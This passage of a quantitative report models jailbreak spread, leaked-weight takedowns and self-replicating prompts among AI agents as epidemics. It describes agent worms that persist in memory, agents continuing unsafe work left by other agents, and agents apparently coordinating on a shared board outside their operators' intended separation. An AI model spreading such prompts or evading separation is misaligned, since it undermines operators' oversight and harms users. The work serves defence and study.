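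Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report in June 2026 was much faster, but it followed an unusual government intervention. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a company source, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The formal letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

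The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. Users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with the new classifier in place. The classifier itself probably took less time than that, because the government also had to lift the controls. Companies may work more slowly on reports that don't take a major product offline.

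The case is better evidence of how quickly a jailbreak can be stopped than of how dangerous it was. Shutting off Fable 5 stopped the jailbreak from working there within hours. But Anthropic found that several less capable models, including another company's open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so someone who wanted the same help could get it from another model without a jailbreak.

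Providers can also patch before release. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ahead of its launch in July 2026, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often developing them within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by the security company Penligent. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, and that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

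A company's claim to have fixed a jailbreak is hard for outsiders to check. The same institute found a universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem prevented it from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a more serious dispute, in which a researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic marked them as resolved, but that one still worked with the same prompts a few days before the company's stock market listing in November. This is his account alone, but if it is accurate, the patch either never worked or stopped working after a later change to the model. In both cases, users would have moved back from the removed group to the susceptible one.

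Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, because outsiders currently cannot tell. They also disagree about how fast a fix can be with Google, which has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because a developer could block one class quickly and still need years to make a model hard to jailbreak in general.

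If the number of people sharing a jailbreak doubled every 2.3 days, as in the earlier worked example, about 20 people would be sharing it when a patch arrived on day 10, or about 300 if the patch arrived on day 19. If most users instead learn of the jailbreak from one widely read post, the patch has to come within hours to prevent much of its use. Anthropic has said that it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

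### Account bans as isolation

Banning an account is the closest equivalent to isolating a patient, but neither a forum nor a model provider can isolate a user completely. A user banned from a forum can still try jailbreaks on the model, and a user banned by the provider can still post them on the forum. In an epidemic model of sharing, only the forum's ban directly reduces transmission. The provider's ban mainly reduces harm, although people who can no longer test jailbreaks may share fewer of them.

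Forums could ban the most active sharers. Banning the 28 persistent accounts in the 2023 data before they started posting would have prevented about 250 of the 1,405 posts, plus any that other people copied from them. The remaining posts came from hundreds of accounts, most of which posted once. Banning an account after its only post prevents nothing further unless the forum also deletes the post.

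Unlike ordinary contact tracers, providers can record what users send. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and monitors use to detect and shut down successful attacks. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak could search such records for everyone who has used it, without working out who told whom. However, a 30-day record would miss earlier use, and the larger clusters in the 2023 data lasted 208 days on average.

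Banned users can also come back. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from an unauthorised reseller for $4, and at that price a ban is a small inconvenience. As with re-uploads of leaked weights, if half of banned users return at once, the provider has to ban users twice as fast to have the same effect. Identity checks would make returning harder, but they would also burden lawful users, and a reseller's customers would still appear under the reseller's name.

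### Finding a jailbreak without copying it

People can also find a jailbreak through their own experiments, which adds a term to the SIR equation for infectious users:

dI/dt = βSI + αS − γI

Here α is the rate at which a susceptible user finds a working jailbreak independently. It corresponds to the publicity rate p in the Bass model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would use a jailbreak if they had one, and that one in 100,000 of them independently finds one each day. That gives ten new finders a day. If moderation holds the reproduction number at 0.83, each finder starts a chain averaging six users, including the finder, so about 60 people a day get a jailbreak. Removing every post would reduce this to ten a day. Reducing it further would require a more robust model or fewer people trying to find jailbreaks.

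Published tests suggest that α varies greatly between models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a study that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. By contrast, Anthropic said in June that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

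All of these testers were experts, and the UK institute had privileged access to GPT-5.6, so an ordinary user would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. A jailbreak posted on a forum may save an expert only an afternoon's work, but it is far more useful to someone who could never have found it. Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing in 2023, so deleting posts may mainly affect less skilled users.

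It is not always clear whether a jailbreak was copied or discovered independently. One that appears on the day of a model's release may be a new discovery, an old prompt that still works or an old idea with new wording. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the highest discoverability score to techniques that are already public and to those so easy to discover that they might as well be. That makes sense for judging the danger, but the two cases call for different responses. Deleting posts can slow the spread of a jailbreak that is hard to discover, but it does little about one that many people can work out in an afternoon.

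If safeguards continue to improve, fewer people will be able to find jailbreaks on their own, and a larger share of jailbreak users will have to copy or buy one. An epidemic model would then describe jailbreaks better than it does now. Each jailbreak would also be worth more, giving finders a stronger reason to sell it or keep it within a small group.

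## Do prompts that copy themselves between AI agents behave like an epidemic?

A self-copying prompt spreads without anyone sharing it. An AI agent that reads it passes it on during its ordinary work, and the agent's operator may never see it. This makes it more like a scanning worm than a jailbreak posted on a forum. Researchers can run such an outbreak on their own computers and count every case, which they cannot do with leaked weights. But almost all the evidence comes from simulations in which real AI models write the messages and the researchers decide which agents meet and how often.

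### Agents that chat in random pairs

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Agent Smith*, which simulated agents that read text and images and keep recent images in memory. In each round, the program pairs the agents at random. The questioner in each pair picks an image from its memory and asks the answerer about it, and the answerer then stores the image too. The self-copying prompt is an image that agents tend to pick again and that makes them give a harmful reply.

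Write c for the share of agents that carry the image, β for the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean answerer, and γ for the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Half of the agents are answerers. An answerer becomes a new carrier if it is clean, its questioner is a carrier and the transmission succeeds, which has a probability of βc(1 − c). The share of carriers in the next round is therefore

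c + ½βc(1 − c) − γc

When c is small, the number of carriers changes by a factor of about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. β is halved because a carrier is the questioner in only half of its rounds, and answerers do not infect questioners. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2γ). The image dies out if the transmission chance β is at most twice the recovery chance γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, as in any SIS model.

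With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, R0 is 4 and the share of agents carrying the image settles at 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 lowers R0 to 1, and the image then dies out slowly. If half of the agents carried it at the start, about 10% would still carry it after 20 rounds.

Gu and colleagues reported that the image reached almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. It took so few rounds because the spread is exponential. If carriers always pass the image on and never lose it, their number grows by half each round, so a population a thousand times larger takes only about 17 more rounds.

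A caption in the paper describes this outbreak as starting from one agent, but the description of the experiment gives 1,024, which the researchers chose to save computing time. One agent could not have produced this outbreak, because if the number of carriers grows by half each round, one carrier becomes about 288,000 on average after 31 rounds. Starting from 1,024 carriers, the equation predicts that 96% of agents carry the image by round 22, which matches the simulation, and 99.9% by round 27. Reaching the same levels from a single carrier would have taken about 17 more rounds. The researchers did start from one agent in smaller runs with 256 agents, and the image still reached nearly all of them.

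The close fit is expected, because the simulation satisfies most of the epidemic model's assumptions by design. Any agent can meet any other, and in the largest runs all agents used the same AI model. In a test where half of the agents used a different AI model, the image still spread to nearly every agent, but the researchers had designed it to work on both models.

Recovery also depended on the size of each agent's memory, which held ten images and dropped the oldest to make room for a new one. When the researchers cut this to two images, the share of infected agents in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. The slower outbreak still reached 90% of agents a few rounds later.

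Some weaker versions of the image kept spreading even though carriers mostly stopped giving the exact harmful reply. These carriers resemble infected people without symptoms. A monitor that checks only for harmful replies would miss them, so the spread they cause would count towards θ, the share of transmission that happens before detection.

### A projection for 40,000 personal agents

By 2026, many people were running agents with lasting memory and access to their users' files and messaging accounts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested self-copying text on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. They used their own copies of the program on an isolated network. A trial succeeded only if the target agent stored the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on in a later conversation. Across five AI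 models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded.

They also measured how far the text travelled. In 90 chains of up to five agents, the average length ranged from 3.0 to 4.8, depending on the route. Chains were shortest when each agent had to write the text out again, because the wording became vaguer with each copy. In another 90 trials, every infected agent was still infected after five restarts, so the measured recovery rate without outside help was zero.

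The projection for the whole population adds assumptions to these measurements. It uses an SIS model in which 40,000 agents all run the same AI model, each agent is in contact with five others per cycle, and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Only the second column of the table contains measurements, and the last column is calculated from the projection's equations.

| AI model | Measured success rate | Projected share infected, 5% cleaned per cycle | Projected share infected, 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning per cycle needed for the worm to die out |
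|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |

The assumed cleaning rate matters more than the differences between AI models. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, more frequent cleaning can prevent a large outbreak if it clears between two-thirds and four-fifths of infected agents per cycle, although they conclude that it cannot. Whether that rate is realistic depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection does not specify. If a cycle lasted an hour, human operators could hardly clear that many agents, but software that checked every agent might.

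The number of contacts matters just as much. If an agent met one new agent every ten cycles instead of five per cycle, the worm would die out among Kimi agents and settle at about 36% among Minimax agents, even with only 5% cleaning. The measured success rates are based on up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. First attempts succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. A contact in the projection is therefore closer to a long exchange than to a single message.

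The paper labels its figures of 2.0 to 4.2 as R0, but they count new infections per cycle. Over a whole infection, which lasts about 20 cycles at the assumed cleaning rate, the reproduction number in the model is between 21 and 32. At that level, over 95% of agents would need protection to stop the outbreak. OpenClaw's sandbox, a setting that restricts what an agent can change, stopped the worm completely in tests, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

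### Assistants that share files

Each agent in *Share-Borne AI Virus* is the assistant of a different simulated person, and text moves between assistants only when one writes a file and another reads it. An infected assistant keeps the prompt in its memory and adds it to files it writes later. The largest simulated communities had 30 assistants and started with three infected files. The researchers ran three such communities with each of four AI models, and the prompt reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants in each of the 12 runs.

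Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the AI model. These reproduction numbers come from counted transmissions, unlike those in the OpenClaw projection. They are still weak evidence about real assistants, because the researchers arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. Each average also comes from only 19 to 30 early cases, and an outside service repaired the prompt as it passed between assistants. In a separate test without that service, on one AI model, a single infected file fully infected 21% of assistants.

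Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Chance would produce some of this unevenness even if all assistants were equally infectious. Since 32 of the 318 were given an infected file at the start, the assistants caused at most 286 infections, an average of 0.9 each. At that average, chance alone would leave about 41% infecting nobody, and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions.

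The remaining unevenness differed between AI models. The dispersion parameter k, which is smaller when spread is more uneven, was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no unevenness beyond chance, and none infected more than three others. Kimi's low value is probably due largely to one assistant that infected 19 others.

Many of the infections came from files that stayed in circulation. In one run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another, the first assistant to read an infected file resisted it, but three others later read the same file and were infected. They and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections.

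A model with two populations, files and assistants, therefore fits better than one with only assistants, much as leaked weights involve both public copies and downloaders. Resetting an assistant's memory removes one case, but the assistant can catch the prompt again from the next infected file it reads.

Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to assistants seldom coming across infected files. In smaller simulations, a clean assistant that read an infected file took on the prompt 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Exponential growth would have been hard to see in any case, because three initial cases in a population of 30 can double only about three times.

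### Contagion or a shared meeting place?

Agents may also pick up unsafe behaviour from one another even when no text copies itself. Wu and colleagues at the technology company Tencent proposed in September 2026 that an agent rarely invents an unsafe shortcut but often continues one that another agent has started. They tested this in 20 scenarios with four AI models. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time. When the researchers gave them another agent's unfinished unsafe work to continue, this rose to between 40% and 95%. The agents were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to take a harmful action this way than when someone asked for it directly.

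The test cannot show how often unsafe behaviour begins. It used 20 scenarios, so 5% is a single scenario, and a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues also did not observe a chain or estimate R0. They produced the unsafe work with a modified AI model and examined only the agent that received it.

Their experiment measured something closer to the chance of infection per exposure, and did not measure how many other agents each agent's work reaches. If every agent that continued unsafe work also passed it on, then at 40% the behaviour would spread if each agent's work reached more than 2.5 others on average. At 95%, reaching slightly more than one would be enough.

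In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart joined the same message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message, and many more joined as OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

This looks at least as much like a hub as like contagion. If agents find the board by themselves, the number of newcomers depends on how many agents are running, so one would expect a rise after each launch. Wu and colleagues list several ways the agents might have found the board, including a hidden channel between them, shared task materials and independent discovery, and consider the public evidence too thin to choose among them. One could check whether agents in a new batch found the board faster when more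 agents were already using it.

If agents recruit one another, responders have to find and isolate those that have joined. If the agents each find the same board on their own, closing it stops them from meeting there, though they could find another.

### Detecting, tracing and resetting agents

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) again studies agents that chat in random pairs. Its analysis gives the same threshold as *Agent Smith*, and its defence raises the recovery rate. Before chatting with others, each agent holds several practice conversations with itself in different roles. If these keep returning to the same image and similar replies, the program treats the agent as infected. It then deletes the newest image or, for an older infection, searches the memory by repeatedly splitting it in half.

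The researchers started with four infected agents out of 128. Without a defence, the image eventually infected all 128. With the defence, they counted at most seven agents as infected in any test.

Because of this threshold, even an imperfect detector can end the outbreak. The transmission chance β cannot exceed one, so clearing half of the carriers each round is enough, however infectious the image is. In two tests, the detector found 92% and 96% of infected agents.

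It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean agents. The published rates imply that about 30% of the agents in those tests were infected. If only 1% were, about seven in eight alarms would be false, and checking 40,000 agents once would produce around 2,600 false alarms. A person could not review that many every cycle. But an agent may lose only a few harmless images to a false alarm, so software could act on every alarm without human approval, and there would be no fixed daily limit on how many it could handle.

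Text needs a different detector. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an off-the-shelf classifier to check assistants' stored memories. It flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. Asking the classifier whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user reduced the false alarms on those 24 to four.

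Once a detector has found one case, tracing is much easier among agents than among people. Contact tracers depend on what patients remember and have to persuade them to isolate. An agent's operator can record every message and file the agent reads, with the exact time, and can stop the agent immediately and restore its memory from a saved copy.

In the large file-sharing simulations, logs produced 1,299 links between assistants that had read one another's files. The researchers traced each infection to the last file from an infected source that the assistant had read before it was infected. They also examined the file itself in 24 cases, and it was infected in 23 of them. Tracing backward from any of the 14 assistants infected by the file from step 5 would lead to that file, and tracing forward from the file would lead to every other assistant that had read it. Half of the infections caused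 by files occurred within three time steps of the file's creation, so even automated tracing would have to be quick.

A reset works only if it restores a state from before the infection. The OpenClaw trials showed that restarting is not enough, because the stored text remains. Logs also help identify a clean saved copy, because they record when the agent first read the prompt. The same search also has to remove infected files, or the restored agents may read them again.

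The researchers could trace so well because they had every log. Real assistants belong to many people and companies, each of which sees only part of the network, and the logs contain private messages and documents. Suppose tracers can follow a link only if the operators of both assistants share their logs. If the operators of a random half of all assistants do so, tracers can follow a quarter of the links. The early reproduction number in the file-sharing simulations averaged 1.66, so tracing would have to prevent about 40% of transmission to stop the outbreak from growing. That would require logs from at least 63% of assistants, even if tracers reached every case they could see before it spread further.

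## Which models fit leaks and jailbreaks better, and what capacity do they imply?

People who hold leaked weights can upload them again after a takedown, so a better model than SIR would count public copies and holders separately. A provider can patch a jailbreak for every user at once, so for jailbreaks it makes more sense to count working jailbreaks than people.

The two models below are illustrations with invented rates, not published results. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* also pairs two populations, but in that paper a contaminated AI model can recover when its developer retrains it. Someone who holds leaked weights has no similar reason to give them up.

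### Public copies and private holders

Let P be the number of public copies and H the number of private holders. Suppose that each public copy gets a downloads a day from new people, that each holder uploads ρ public copies a day, and that hosts remove copies at a rate of δ per day, so a copy lasts 1/δ days on average. (Earlier, ρ was the number of new copies per removal. Here it is a daily rate per holder.) The equations are:

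dP/dt = ρH − δP

dH/dt = aP

Nothing reduces H, because holders keep their copies.

To find the growth rate, suppose that P and H both grow at the same rate g. The second equation then gives H = aP/g. Substituting this into the first gives g² + δg − aρ = 0, and the positive solution is

g = (−δ + √(δ² + 4aρ))/2

The square root is larger than δ whenever a and ρ are above zero, so g is positive and the number of holders keeps growing, however fast takedown is. When takedown is fast, g is close to aρ/δ, so if copies are removed in half the time, the number of holders takes about twice as long to double.

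The assumptions in the table are 50 downloads a day per copy (a = 50), one upload per holder every 1,000 days (ρ = 0.001), and one public copy and no holders at the start.

| Average time to takedown | Holders double every | Holders on day 30 | Holders on day 60 | Removals per day on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 333 days | 2 | 2 | almost none |
| 1 day | 14.5 days | 190 | 800 | 0.8 |
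| 3 days | 6.2 days | 2,600 | 75,000 | 56 |
| 7 days | 4.2 days | 14,000 | 1.9 million | 895 |

The earlier takedown example had a threshold because only one downloader in 500 ever uploaded the file. Here, every holder eventually uploads it and keeps uploading it, so there is no limit to how many copies one holder can cause.

The average also hides large differences between holders. Cuevas (2010), in *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?*, identified the publishers of more than 55,000 torrents and found that a small fraction of them accounted for 66% of the content and 75% of the downloads. Suppose one holder in 1,000 uploads a copy every day and the rest never do. The average ρ is still 0.001, but there is an 83% chance that none of the first 190 holders is an uploader. Most leaks would then stop by themselves, and a few would grow much faster than in the table.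 Finding the persistent uploader would help more than removing copies faster.

### The daily workload

The team removes δP copies a day. While the leak grows steadily, this equals ρH × δ/(δ + g), which is less than the ρH copies uploaded each day. With 10,000 holders, people upload ten copies a day, and the team removes 9.5 a day if takedown takes one day on average, but 4.7 if it takes seven, because more copies are still waiting to be removed. Faster takedown therefore means more removals a day for a given number of holders, but far fewer in total, because the number of holders grows more slowly.

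A team that can remove C copies a day falls permanently behind once ρH exceeds C. With a capacity of 200 a day, this happens above 200,000 holders. A team that passed the earlier tipping point of C/r public copies could recover with temporary help. Here, temporary help would clear the backlog, but the backlog would return because takedown can't reduce the number of holders.

### What if the audience runs out or loses interest?

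The 1.9 million holders in the table are more than many leaks could attract. If only N people would ever want the file, the second equation becomes

dH/dt = aP(1 − H/N)

With an N of 100,000, half of the audience has the file after about 41 days if takedown takes seven days, and after about 160 days if it takes one. The faster takedown delays this point by about four months, but everyone who wants the file eventually gets it in both cases.

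The audience limit also caps the workload. Once nearly everyone has the file, holders upload ρN = 100 copies a day, and the team has to remove that many every day indefinitely. By then the removals protect hardly anyone, because few people are still looking for the file.

Interest may fade before the audience runs out. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tracked how many fine-tuned versions people made of published models. They used a curve from research on scientific citations:

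c(t) = exp(F × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here c is the number of versions after t months, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. F measures how attractive the model is, μ how soon adoption peaks and σ how long interest lasts. Differentiating the formula shows that growth is proportional to c + 1 times a level of interest that depends only on the model's age. New versions therefore appear faster when more already exist, as in an epidemic, but growth slows because the model gets old, not because people become immune. The curve fitted most models but failed for ten of the 50 with the most fine-tuned versions. All ten were recent releases.

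When interest in a leak fades over time, fast takedown limits how many people ever get the file, whereas in the model with constant interest it only delays the spread. Suppose downloads per copy start at 50 a day and fall exponentially, with an average wait of 30 days, and nothing else limits the audience. The leak then ends with roughly 200 holders if takedown takes one day, and roughly 60,000 if it takes seven. Interest in a leaked model that remains useful might not fade like this, and the surviving WizardLM 2 page was still getting hundreds of downloads a day after two years.

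### Hosts that ignore notices

Suppose a share f of uploads goes to hosts that never remove anything, and copies there attract as many downloads as copies elsewhere. Even if every other host removes copies instantly, the leak grows at a rate of √(f × aρ). If f is 5%, the number of holders doubles every 13.9 days, slightly faster than if all hosts took a day to remove each copy. Once cooperative hosts remove copies within a day, persuading one more host to cooperate could therefore slow the leak more than making removal even faster.

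The evidence from piracy is discouraging for takedowns. *Clickonomics* (Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues, 2013) found that action against sites hosting pirated files had a rather limited overall impact. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found that blocking a single site in 2012 led users to visit other piracy sites more and did not increase their use of legal ones. Blocking several sites worked better, because it took users more effort to find and learn to use an alternative.

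Takedowns can also draw attention to what they remove. Claussen's *Catch Me If You Can* reports that after the German-language streaming site kino.to closed, people who had never used it but read news articles about the closure visited piracy sites substantially more. The effect came largely from articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal consequences. If publicity about a takedown doubled downloads from 50 to 100 a day per copy, the number of holders would double every 7.6 days instead of every 14.5, even with one-day takedown. A second day of delay would speed up the spread by about as much.

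### Suppressing a leak is easier than eradicating it

Suppressing a leak means keeping public copies rare, but eradicating it requires finding every copy. Suppose there are 100 copies and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would find 95 on average, but the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.3% chance of finding each one.

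A second search that also found 95% of the remaining copies would raise the chance of eradication to 78%. This works only if the first search missed copies by chance. If it missed them because they were on private disks, the second search would miss them too.

Copies can also reappear without anyone deciding to upload them. Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009), in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, followed 46,227 torrents over 38 days. In the first month, 38% lost every user with a complete copy, but such users returned in 64% of the affected torrents. The gaps lasted 43 hours on average. The researchers think these users returned mainly because torrent programs automatically rejoin old torrents when they start. If a tracer had closed each case when the last user with a complete copy left, the full file would often have become available again within days.

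The value of suppression depends on the kind of harm. If people use a leaked image model to make sexual images of others, each additional user adds to the harm, and halving the number of holders might roughly halve it. Other harms may need only one capable holder. Suppose one holder in 10,000 is willing and able to cause a disaster with a leaked model. On day 30 in the table, the chance that at least one such person has the file is about 2% with one-day takedown and 76% with seven-day takedown.

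This calculation probably overstates how much takedown helps, because it treats holders as a random sample. A well-funded group that wants the model could download it within hours, or may have stolen it itself. Against such a group, only preventing the leak or acting in the first hours would help, and the number of copies removed later would be a poor measure of the remaining danger.

### Jailbreak variants as arrivals

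For a hosted model, suppose that new jailbreak variants appear at random at an average rate of λ per week, and that each works for T weeks on average until the provider patches it. Queueing theorists call this an M/G/∞ queue, and *Availability of titles on peer-to-peer file sharing networks* (2012) describes its use for torrents, where the arrivals are users who each stay for a while. The average number of working variants is λT, and the share of time with none is

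exp(−λT)

If two variants appear each week and each works for three weeks before it is patched, six are live on average. At least one works 99.75% of the time. The gaps with no working variant last half a week on average, and the periods between gaps average nearly four years.

For there to be no working variant half of the time, λT must fall to ln 2 (0.693). With two arrivals a week, that means patches must take about 2.4 days on average, counted from when someone first has the jailbreak. To raise the share of time with no working variant to 90%, patches must take about nine hours on average. If they took 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was shut down, more than five variants would be working on average at the same arrival rate.

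If a patch for one variant also blocks enough future ones to halve the arrival rate, the provider has 4.9 days instead of 2.4 to meet the same target. Bunching also helps, because the provider can treat several variants that appear together after a model's release as one arrival if one patch stops them all.

These figures assume that the provider works on every variant at the same time. A team that patches one at a time needs spare capacity. If it notices variants immediately and can complete μ patches a week, the share of time with no working variant is 1 − λ/μ, where λ is the average number of new variants a week. With two new variants a week, the team needs to be able to complete four patches a week to have no working variant half of the time, and 20 a week to have none 90% of the time. If each variant takes a day to notice, the team needs capacity for six patches a week, instead of four,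 to have no working variant half of the time.

Suppose that a patch takes this team three days on average, so it can complete 2.3 a week, slightly more than the number that arrive. If arrivals and working times vary randomly (with exponential distributions), variants wait so long in the queue that each lasts 21 days on average, and an average of six are live at any time. Users would almost always have a working jailbreak, even though the team clears every report.

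The same formula applies to leaked weights if downloaders who find one copy gone use another. Downloads then depend on whether at least one public copy is up, not on how many are. With 1,000 holders and one upload a day between them, no copy is available 37% of the time if takedown takes a day, and 96% of the time if it takes an hour. With 10,000 holders and ten uploads a day, a copy is almost always available if takedown takes a day, and none is available 66% of the time if it takes an hour. Even then, someone who keeps checking would eventually get the file.

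### The case for keeping SIR

SIR has fewer rates to estimate, and there are reasonable arguments that it is good enough for some purposes. One is early growth. If hosts remove public copies quickly, P stays close to ρH/δ, and the two equations reduce to

dH/dt ≈ (aρ/δ)H

This is the early SIR equation with a transmission rate of aρ/δ and no recovery. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to the reproduction number, similarly says that a model of direct transmission works well for diseases spread through water or surfaces if conditions in the environment change fast, but may fail if the pathogen persists there. With one-day takedown, the shortcut gives a doubling time of 13.9 days, close to the correct 14.5. With seven-day takedown, it gives 2.0 days instead of 4.2, so it is inaccurate for leaks that hosts take down slowly.

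Early growth is also a poor guide to final size, whichever curve is used. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. It had 10.9 million about eight months after its release, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The two counts may be defined differently, but that could hardly explain a more than hundredfold difference.

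SIR's relatives do better at comparing delays. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, used a self-exciting process, in which each post raises the rate of further posts for a while. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) had shown that an extended version of such a process produces new events at the same rate as SIR produces infections, once one averages over the unseen recoveries. Schneider and Rizoiu write n for the number of posts that one post directly leads to, which they compare to R0, and n' for the number it leads to before removal. If moderators remove all the harmful posts that follow after the same delay, the share of those posts that they prevent is

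(n − n')/(1 − n')

They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For a hashtag about climate denial, n was 0.75, and a post produced half of its direct responses within 7.5 minutes. Removal after 24 hours prevented about 14% of direct responses but 29% of all later posts, because each prevented response would have led to others. For a nationalist hashtag with an n of 0.44, removal after 24 hours prevented about 20% of direct responses but only 13% of all later posts. Moderators with limited time may therefore do the most good by focusing on the content that spreads most.

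However, the result depends on abandoning SIR's constant rates. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that a post's influence fades quickly at first and then very slowly. If it had halved every 7.5 minutes, practically nothing would have remained to prevent after a day. The 29% also comes from a fitted model, and nobody removed posts to test it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that 90% of engagement on Facebook came within 30 hours, and that removals nearly a week after the US Capitol riot prevented less than 1% of predicted future engagement. An epidemic model can therefore help compare removal delays if someone first measures how responses are spread over time.

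The best argument for SIR may be that epidemiologists can add carriers, who stay infectious for a long time, and an environment in which the pathogen survives. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging infectious disease models to interpret randomized controlled trials*, describe a model in which infected people shed a pathogen into the environment and others catch it there. Holders correspond to infected people, and public copies to the pathogen in the environment. In the notation used here, with γ for the rate at which holders lose the file or stop being willing to share it, their formula becomes

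R0 = aρ/(γδ)

If γ is zero, R0 has no finite value, which is why the copies-and-holders model has no threshold. If holders stay willing for 30 days on average, the leak shrinks when takedown takes less than 16 hours, but if they stay willing for a year, takedown has to take less than 80 minutes. SIR with carriers therefore describes leaks well, but whether containment is possible depends on γ. This rate is hard to measure because a holder who has lost interest looks the same as one who is waiting.

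Such a model also helps when there are several routes of spread. Brouwer and colleagues estimated an R0 of 1.10 for diarrhoea in a trial in Bangladesh: 0.42 from water, 0.20 from contaminated objects and 0.48 from everything else. No route was likely to sustain the disease alone. If the same were true of a leak's hosting sites, torrents and private groups, completely closing one route could be enough to stop the spread. But if one route had an R0 above 1 by itself, the leak would continue to grow even if every other route were closed.

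### Which rates could someone measure?

Counts of public copies cannot separate a from ρ, because the growth rate g depends on δ and the product aρ. A leak with many downloads and few re-uploaders can produce the same curve as one with few downloads and many re-uploaders. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) shows that models of waterborne disease have the same problem. Even with perfect data, counts of new infections cannot separate how much pathogen people shed from how easily it infects others, but measuring the pathogen in the water reveals the shedding rate. Download counts for a leak similarly give the value of a, and ρ then follows from the product aρ.

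| Rate | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per copy (a) | Record each host's download counter daily | Automated downloads, and torrents without a counter |
| Uploads per holder (ρ) | Divide new public copies per day by the estimated number of holders | Nobody can count holders who got the file privately |
| Takedown rate (δ) | Compare the dates when copies appeared and disappeared | Copies that nobody noticed are missing |
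| Share on uncooperative hosts (f) | Send notices and record which hosts act | Hosts may respond differently to a more serious leak |
| New jailbreak variants (λ) | Count independent reports and forum posts | Finders may keep variants private |
| Life of a variant (T) | Retest known variants every day until they fail | The starting date is often unknown |

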